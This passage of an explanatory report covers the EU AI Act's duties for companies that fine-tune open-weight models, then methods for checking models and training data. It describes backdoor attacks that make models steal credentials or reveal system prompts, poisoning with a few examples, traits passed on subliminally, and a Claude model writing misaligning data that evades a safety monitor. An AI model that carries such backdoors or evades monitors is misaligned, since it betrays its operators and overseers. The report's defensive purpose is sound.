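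The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The insurer's assistant answers questions about policies and claims, so it should fall outside the list. That could change if the insurer let it assess applicants for life cover. The position is less clear if underwriters make the decisions themselves but use the assistant to summarise medical histories. CERRE finds a similar uncertainty over staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

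The table shows where the different organisations usually stand.

| Organisation | What it controls | Usual position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Pre-training, original safety training and documentation | Provider of the model |
| Repository that hosts the files | The copy that others download | Not the provider; the developer that uploaded the model is |
| Fine-tuning service | The training process and usually the customised weights | Depends on the case, especially on who controls the weights |
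| Downstream developer | The fine-tuning data, the purpose and the finished product | May be provider of the AI system; provider of the model only after a significant change |

A footnote in the Commission's guidelines leaves it unclear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a provider's interface. It might be the customer or the provider, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the original developer runs the service and keeps the weights, there is a good argument that the developer made the change. The customised model would then be part of the original model's life cycle, and the developer would have to keep its documentation up to date.

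### What changed in 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has also published answers to common questions about them. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office says duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. The office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies so far and expects to use its formal powers when those talks fail.

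EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028, though CERRE noted in June that the change still needed formal adoption. The AI Office was also still preparing guidelines on modified systems and on how responsibilities are divided along the supply chain.

### Is computing power the right test?

The compute test is easy to apply because a company can do the calculation before it trains anything, and the European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Most companies that fine-tune are so far below the threshold that they can tell without legal advice. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Deciding case by case what counts as a "significant change" could instead cost a five-person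 company more than the training run.

Computing power is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety behaviour. A very small fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals. Editing the weights directly, as Xu and colleagues did to make their "abliterated" copies of Apertus 1.5, can do the same without an ordinary training run. The Commission justifies the duties for large modifications of systemic-risk models partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. This argument also applies to small runs, since the provider can hardly foresee what thousands of strangers will do with them.

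The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission also calls the one-third threshold "indicative", so it could in principle treat a training run below it as a significant change if the run greatly increased a model's systemic risk. The *General FAQ* gives companies little reason to expect this, since it says modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed the threshold.

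Lowering the threshold for becoming a provider would not solve the problem by itself. If the insurer became the provider of its fine-tuned model, it would have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. But the Act requires providers to evaluate risks only for models with systemic risk, and this base model is below the 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute above which the Act presumes such risk. The insurer would therefore still have no duty, as a model provider, to count unsafe answers.

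Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases risks. This could cover a small fine-tuning run that removes safeguards. However, companies would have less legal certainty, because they could no longer determine their position from a compute calculation alone. Hacker and Holweg would also offer small and medium-sized firms simpler ways to comply but leave their liability unchanged.

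### Who answers for a change below the line?

The Act leaves a gap for modifications that are too small to make the downstream developer a new provider. Orrick concludes that the original provider implicitly remains responsible for the model's compliance. But the Act does not require the downstream developer to tell the original provider about the change. If the insurer downloaded the model, the original provider may not know that the insurer exists.

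Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing the testing instead. The original developer would test the base model under general conditions, and the downstream developer would test the modified model in the setting where it will be used. Keeping a copy of the base model also helps trace a fault. If the fine-tuned model gives more unsafe answers than the base model to the same harmful requests, the insurer's training probably caused the increase.

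The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. They want the same test to decide who is a new provider and who is a new manufacturer. Until courts rule on this, the insurer should not assume that staying below the compute threshold protects it from a customer's claim.

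### Do US state laws reach companies that only fine-tune?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself. On that wording, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not have to count the computing the original developer used.

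The insurer's run used about one 24-millionth of the computing needed to reach the California threshold, and training its base model took only about a sixteenth. The law's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large insurer may well earn that much, but revenue alone does not bring it under the law.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and are also aimed at large frontier developers, so a company that only fine-tunes a model like the insurer's should fall outside them too. Like EU law, they therefore do little to make such a company check its model's safety behaviour after training.

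### What contracts should settle

If the insurer used a fine-tuning service, a contract could fill many of these gaps. It should spell out the clauses that NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommend, and add some others:

- Audit rights: the insurer needs evidence of how the service protects the conversations and the customised weights. The service may want rights of its own, and Orrick advises model providers to ask for audits and for prompt reports of any fine-tuning that the customer does itself.
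- Use of data: the contract should say whether the service may train other models on the conversations, who can read them, and when it must delete them along with the adapter.
- Notice of vulnerabilities and updates: the insurer needs to hear about security flaws quickly and about model changes before they happen. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where an update makes one system's risk scores more accurate, but a second system that relies on those scores could get worse without anyone touching it.
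- Withdrawal of the base model: an adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so the insurer would lose its assistant if the service retired that model. It needs a notice period long enough to train and test a replacement.
- Costs and liability: the parties should agree who updates the documentation, who tests safety behaviour after each change, and who pays if a regulator fines one of them for the other's breach.

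A company that downloads an open-weight model rarely gets to negotiate any of this. Cooley warns that the company may have no indemnity from the developer for harmful or inaccurate outputs. The licence can still restrict what the company does, for example by limiting commercial use or banning the use of the model's outputs to train a competing model. Developers have less freedom to add conditions if they want the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions for safety, but a licence that bars commercial use does not qualify.

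The insurer should therefore keep a verified copy of the base model in case the developer removes the download, and assign a named person to watch for security notices. The copy will still work after the developer stops supporting the model, but nobody will be obliged to fix it. If privacy law allows, the insurer should also keep its cleaned dataset and training scripts so it can train a new adapter on a different base model.

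## How can a downloaded model be checked before anyone builds on it?

A downloaded model can cause harm in three ways. Its files may contain code that attacks the computer, they may differ from the files the developer published, or the weights may contain a backdoor, which produces harmful behaviour under certain conditions. A safe file format prevents most code attacks, and signed hashes reveal a swapped file. Nobody can yet rule out a backdoor. Scanners find many of the ones researchers plant for tests but miss others, and further training does not reliably remove backdoors.

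### Files that run code when a program opens them

Developers long saved model weights in pickle, a file format for Python, the main programming language for AI. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the program had in memory, and the program that loads the file runs them. Because these instructions can call other functions on the computer, an attacker can add one that downloads a script or copies passwords, and take over the machine before anyone uses the model.

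Weight-only formats such as safetensors have no place for such instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of each table's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommend these formats wherever possible and find they rarely have significant downsides. If a model exists only as a pickle file, a safe-loading setting makes the library accept tables of numbers and reject most other content. That protection depends on the library, and the agencies note that several major AI frameworks have had critical flaws in how they load files, so the insurer should install updates before it opens any model file.

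Malware scanners look for suspicious instructions in a file without running them. A clean scan is weaker evidence of safety than a file format that cannot hold code. According to the same agencies, researchers found in 2025 that malicious model files were still reaching popular sharing platforms undetected by security checks.

A weight-only format protects only the weights file. A model may also come with installation scripts or its own program code, which somebody has to read before running. The chat template needs checking too. It is a short piece of logic that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives, and an attacker could alter it to insert a hidden instruction whenever a customer mentions a particular word. GGUF, a common format for quantised models, stores the template inside the model file. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* counted over 180,000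 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF. People can read a template, unlike weights, and the company advises comparing it with the original developer's version.

### Is this the file that the developer published?

The insurer's 140-gigabyte model would probably arrive as dozens of files. Checking them takes five steps:

1. Hashing: the developer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the settings, the tokenizer and the chat template.
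2. Signing: the developer lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. An attacker who replaces a file on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it, but cannot produce a new signature without the key.
3. Verification: the insurer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. It should get that key from somewhere other than the download page.
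4. Bill of materials: the insurer records the exact version, the hashes, the source and what the developer disclosed about training.
5. Registry: after testing, a named person approves that version, and the training and live systems load only versions on the approved list.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives a fuller list of what to record about training data, including each source's version and origin, its hashes, the number of tokens, and every transformation of the raw data. The coalition, an industry group, also wants developers to sign each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and verify it before the next stage of training. It warns that loose storage permissions could let an insider alter the weights between stages. The insurer should therefore recheck the hashes each time it loads the model, since the weights could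 be altered after the first check.

A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed these exact files, but not that they trained the model, that the training data was clean or that the model is safe. A developer can unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. A stranger can also publish an altered model and sign it with their own valid key. Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice to establish provenance before testing behaviour addresses whether the signer deserves trust, which a signature cannot show.

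If the insurer downloads somebody else's four-bit version of a model, none of the weight hashes will match the original developer's. It would do better to download the original, verify it and quantise it on its own machines.

### What lineage tools can establish

Laufer and colleagues traced the family trees of shared models largely from what uploaders had recorded, but an uploader can leave out a parent model or name the wrong one. Model-lineage tools, such as Cisco's, aim to identify the model from which another was derived.

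Developers can check a downloaded model's origin by comparing its weights with those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a customised model stays numerically close to its parent. Models trained separately from different random starting points do not match this closely, even if they have the same design, so a close match is strong evidence of descent. Such a match can reveal that the model is falsely labelled, that its parent's licence bars commercial use, or that a developer withdrew the parent because of a fault.

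With both sets of weights, the insurer could also subtract one from the other to see what kind of change somebody made. A merged rank-16 adapter leaves a difference that 16 columns and 16 rows can nearly reproduce, whereas full fine-tuning normally leaves a more complicated one. But ancestry alone cannot distinguish a model with a backdoor from a harmless customised version, because both descend from the original.

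### How attackers can put a backdoor in a model

*The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50 and ran the model in a coding agent. The agent behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and then stole credentials. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

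An attacker who can edit the weights directly hardly needs to train the model. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a method that takes over rarely used neurons, which are small groups of weights that respond to particular patterns. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The edited model wrote the attacker's command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and never did so without the trigger in the sessions they checked. On two larger models, success ranged from 51% to 99.5%.

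In a model with 8 billion weights and the usual dimensions for its size, seven neurons hold about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total, so a lineage tool would find a nearly perfect match between the edited model and the original. Ordinary tests would not help much either, because one of the larger edited models kept most of its mathematics score and fell only from 46.59% to 42.05% on a test of agent tasks. Comparing hashes would expose the edit immediately if somebody made it after publication, but not if the publisher made it.

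Hidden behaviour can also be stored outside the main weights. Some newer models consult separate memory tables while processing text. In *BadEngram*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) altered only those tables, so a check of the main weights alone would miss the attack. In a controlled model, the trigger worked 96.6% of the time, and the behaviour was falsely activated on 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger. On two standard sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 47.8% and 64.0% of the time with the trigger, and at most 0.9% of the time without it.

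A backdoor can be designed to activate only on particular hardware. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the security company CertiK used these differences to create such a backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). A test on a laptop or a rented server may therefore miss a backdoor that activates on the insurer's own machines.

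These are mostly demonstrations by researchers and security companies, some of which sell protection. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing method. Its success rates measure how often the model writes the command, not how often a complete attack works. The possible damage depends heavily on what the model can do. The insurer's assistant only writes text, so a command to download a program would appear on the customer's screen. If the insurer let the assistant approve claims or look up policies, the same backdoor could cost it money or expose customers' records.

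### Searching for an unknown trigger

To test for a backdoor directly, someone has to find an input that activates it without knowing what to look for. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for Microsoft that takes advantage of a side effect of training. A model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

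1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. Backdoored models often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and calculates a suspicion score.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

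The score in step 3 combines three measurements, averaged over the questions:

L = γA + δH + ζD

A is how much attention the model gives the fragment while processing the question. H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token prediction. D is based on how likely the model's normal answer remains once the fragment is added. The Greek letters are fixed weights for these three terms. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D because the model processes it almost separately from the question, its output becomes unusually certain, and its normal answer becomes unlikely. The fragments with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

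Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed insult, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure program code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also compared the scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-insult models:

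| Base model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output. ICLScan puts a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows it. ICLScan had to be given the attacker's exact output to detect any of these models, but the new scanner did not.

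A scanner that raises no false alarms in 13 models could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 20%. On a platform where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that wrongly flagged even 5% of clean models would raise more than 50 false alarms for every real detection.

The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the insurer's. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response, and that users should treat it as one defence among several. The scanner relies on the model having learned the backdoor from training examples, but Microsoft's own neuron-editing method can calculate the new weights directly, so there may be few or no examples for the scanner to recover.

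An outside experiment found the same weakness with a backdoor triggered by a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a message expressing obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. They tested only the scanner's starting assumption, with simpler settings than Microsoft's, but the scanner's later steps cannot find a trigger that never appears in the outputs.

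### What a larger benchmark found

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) made about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, and others labelled dangerous messages as safe, turned negative in tone, or criticised a particular famous person. The backdoors did not always work. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the strongest refusal backdoor produced harmful answers to 40% of requests with the trigger and none of the requests without it, while the backdoor that made the model criticise a famous person worked every time.

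The simplest search was the most successful. The team added the true trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, which required about 3.6 million answers for one model. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the true trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one, only ordinary jailbreaks, which need no backdoor.

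These results are better than a real defender could expect, because the answer was already on the list. If an attacker chose a pair of tokens, the insurer would have 576 million combinations to try from a list of the same size. The defender also needs to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

False alarms were a serious problem on models that were easy to jailbreak. In one, the median random token made the model answer 53% of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues reduced the false alarms by measuring how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the weights and the model's refusal. Planted triggers lowered this measure much more than most jailbreaks did. They also point out that a model that so many random tokens can jailbreak is suspicious anyway, so the insurer could reject it without learning whether it had a backdoor.

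### Signals inside models and adapters

Other methods look for signs of a backdoor inside the model while it runs. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers and estimates whether it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes scored above 0.99 in controlled tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe can work even if nobody knows the trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only after the trigger has appeared. An attacker who knows about the probe could also train the model to avoid it.

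Researchers have had less success using such signals to switch off a backdoor or work out its trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues pushed the internal numbers of 16 backdoored models in a direction derived from a general-purpose probe, which worked no better than pushing them in random directions. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in models with simple artificial backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

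Adapters are easier to inspect because they are small and contain only the changes to the base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines an adapter without running it. The detector measures how strongly the changes are concentrated in a few patterns and compares the result with that of ordinary adapters. For each of three base models, the researchers used 400 harmless adapters to establish what was normal and tested the detector on 100 poisoned ones. It separated the two groups cleanly. But the base models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the detector examined only the attention matrices, so it could miss a backdoor elsewhere in an adapter.

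In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. The insurer trains its own adapter, so poisoned training data is the greater danger, but detection tools like this would matter if it started from a stranger's adapter.

### Do fine-tuning, pruning and compression remove backdoors?

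NCSC New Zealand and its partners list all three as effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes. Pruning removes some of a model's weights or neurons. The agencies reason that altering the weights can disrupt malware embedded in the model. This is convincing for ordinary malware, where an attacker hides pieces of a program in the digits of the weights, because changing the digits damages the program. But a backdoor is learned behaviour, and it can survive small changes to the weights, as the model's knowledge of English does.

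Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study made this problem widely known in 2024. Its researchers trained backdoors into language models and then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

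*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to what the insurer plans to do. Its backdoor makes the model reveal the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, when the input reaches a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the affected model on an unrelated task, sorting news stories, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the stories correctly, against 91.68% for one trained from a clean base, so its accuracy did not expose the backdoor.

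Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes one method that chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks push the model in compatible directions. A second method keeps the trigger and uses an adapter to strengthen an existing backdoor. The results suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how the attacker trained it, which the person downloading the model cannot know.

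Training designed to remove backdoors works better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping to displace the original. They then trained the model to forget the backdoor they had planted. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second erased almost all of those that remained. When a model had up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. An organisation that does not know the original trigger cannot easily confirm that the method worked.

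Hughes and colleagues tested five pruning strategies, which remove parts of a model, on their backdoored models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. But the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to remove. Removing half of the components cut their success rate from 46% to about 26%, but removing 90% raised the rate to between 61% and 81% and lowered MMLU scores to the level of random guessing.

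There is less evidence on how compression affects backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained working backdoors with adapters on base models stored at four and eight bits per weight, so low precision does not prevent a backdoor. Their result does not establish whether quantising a finished model removes an existing backdoor.

As the agencies say, these techniques can weaken some attacks, but the insurer should not count its own fine-tuning as a security measure. Its adapter leaves all the original weights in place, including any that produce a backdoor. The adapter may suppress the backdoor, but nobody designed it to, and the backdoor could return in full if the insurer removed the adapter or trained a new one.

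### The order of checks for the insurer

The insurer should do the cheap and conclusive checks before the expensive and uncertain ones, and load nothing until it has verified the files:

1. Choose the source: download from the original developer, in a weight-only format and at full precision. If the model is a modified copy, use a lineage tool to check its claimed parent, or choose the parent instead.
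2. Isolate the download: put it on a machine with no customer data, no stored passwords and no internet connection after the transfer.
3. Verify every file: recompute the hashes and check the signature. If a hash does not match, delete the files and find out why. If there is no signature, record that as an unresolved risk.
4. Inspect what is not weights: scan the files for malware, read any program code, and compare the chat template with the developer's version.
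5. Load the model with up-to-date software, on the same type of chip and at the same precision as the live assistant will use.
6. Test its behaviour: run a trigger scanner, then send harmful requests with different dates, names, languages and lengths. These variations will catch only the triggers that somebody thought of. Keep the results to compare with the fine-tuned version.
7. Decide: if a scanner finds a working trigger, or random words easily defeat the refusals, choose another base model. There are plenty of others, and the insurer could not be sure that it had cleaned this one.
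8. Record and approve: enter the hashes, test results and known gaps in the bill of materials, and add the exact version to the registry.
9. Check again later: verify the hashes before training and each time the live system starts, and repeat the behaviour tests on the finished assistant. Give the assistant as few permissions as possible and monitor its answers, in case a backdoor has passed every test.

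## How can training data corrupt a model, and what does screening catch?

A base model that passes every check can still learn a backdoor from the data an organisation uses to fine-tune it. In one set of experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Adding clean data does not reliably weaken the backdoor and sometimes strengthens it. Screening finds data that looks wrong, but some harmful data looks harmless to both people and software. An organisation therefore also needs records of where its data came from and a way to retrain without the harmful data. Fine-tuning also carries a privacy risk, because the model may repeat its training records.

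### Why a few poisoned examples are enough

Attackers usually poison training data by adding examples in which an unusual feature of the request, the trigger, always comes with the behaviour they want. An employee of the insurer could slip in 50 conversations in which the customer mentions a certain repair firm and is told that the claim will be paid in full. The finished assistant might then promise payment to anyone who names the firm. NCSC New Zealand and its partners cite reports that attackers are already poisoning AI training data.

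A larger training dataset may not make a model safer from poisoning, although researchers used to assume it did because they measured these attacks by the share of the data an attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016%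 of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once 50 to 90 of them were poisoned. Ninety poisoned examples would be 0.45% of the insurer's 20,000 conversations.

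Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

In the formula, n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. Each extra poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, so the exponent soon approaches zero and the success rate approaches 100%, almost regardless of n. For 80% success, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in one of 100,000. Both figures are lower than the experiments found, and the team warns that other formulas could fit the results too. But the attacker clearly needs only a handful of extra examples when the dataset is 100 times larger.

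This is probably because clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

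Ordinary safety tests would probably miss such a backdoor. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, refused every harmful test request without the trigger but complied with 96% of them with it.

When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. Examples that directly contradicted the backdoor worked faster, and 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. But a defender can write such examples only after discovering what the backdoor does. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study also found that some backdoors survive much more retraining.

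### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In those experiments, clean data mixed in with the poison had little effect either way. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that does almost nothing by itself but creates a backdoor once clean data joins it. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained numbers and no German words.
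2. They removed the German instruction and had the same model continue lists for other users. These were the clean examples.
3. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the poisoned examples alone, or on a mixture of poisoned and clean ones.
4. They asked each copy ordinary questions, with and without the name Michael.

The copy trained only on poisoned examples never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the poisoned data alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean data, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

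The team repeated the comparison with other models and behaviours:

| Model and behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B: answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B: writes like someone from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B: gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
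| Small image classifier: mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to safety, although its effect was the smallest. The trigger was an instruction concerned only with passing the grading script. Without that instruction, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model could link the hidden trait to either. Training favours the smaller change to the weights, which is to link it to the task. The trait then stays out of sight in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. A simple statistical model expresses this as:

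L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is how much of the trait appears when the trigger is present, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data that matches the poisoned data in everything but the trigger and trait. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

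This is a problem for the insurer, because its genuine conversations would closely match any poisoned ones. It also makes it less reliable to test a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a copy of the model on that batch alone. The copy could look fine, and the backdoor would appear only in the full training run.

The effect disappeared when the team removed the names from the number prompts, and in that experiment general instruction data could not replace the matching clean data. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The language models were small, nearly all the training used adapters, and the team made the poisoned data itself. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened an attack. An organisation that does not know what the poisoned data looks like cannot predict which result it will get.

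### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The German experiment builds on a 2025 discovery by Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method. A "teacher" model, told to love cats, continues sequences of numbers. A filter discards every answer containing anything other than numbers and separators. A "student" model trained on the remaining answers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, even though a person who read all the training data would find nothing about cats.

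Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the prompt matched the one used in training and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. They also found that the effect depended on the rank of the adapter and vanished with full fine-tuning. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports a trait transferring under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters.

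They also tested whether teacher and student have to be the same model. Among the students whose preference was stronger than in every control run, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student had started as the same model, and 0.8 points when they had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, another 2026 paper, found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. The main danger is therefore data generated by a model closely related to the one being trained.

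A model can pass a trait to another model through ordinary sentences, not only through numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that when a teacher model that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased unrelated text, training a student model on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The increase was still 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A filter that looks for the trait in the text is therefore unlikely to prevent the transfer. The paper suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

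The insurer's conversations came from people, so it would face this risk mainly if it used an AI model to write extra examples or rewrite the real ones. In that case, it should record the exact model and system prompt, and preferably choose a model from a different family than its base model.

Attackers can also write data specifically to pass a safety screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had a Claude model write training examples meant to misalign a small research model. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and Anthropic also uses other defences. Still, passing a screening tool is weak evidence that data is safe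 if an attacker can test data against the same tool.

### What each defence catches and misses

The first defence is to use trusted sources, which NCSC New Zealand and its partners call a simple but effective way to reduce the risk of poisoned data. The insurer's own records are safer than a dataset from an unknown website, but any customer can type anything into a chat, and a fraudster may guess that the insurer trains on its chats. The insurer could limit how many conversations it takes from any one customer or employee. With a limit of five, an attacker who needed 50 poisoned conversations would have to control ten accounts.

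Quarantine means keeping new data on an isolated system until it has passed a basic check. The agencies recommend quarantining all outside data and running automated scans for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. Quarantine stops an infected file from spreading to other systems and gives staff time to examine the data. A poisoned conversation that reads normally will still pass the check.

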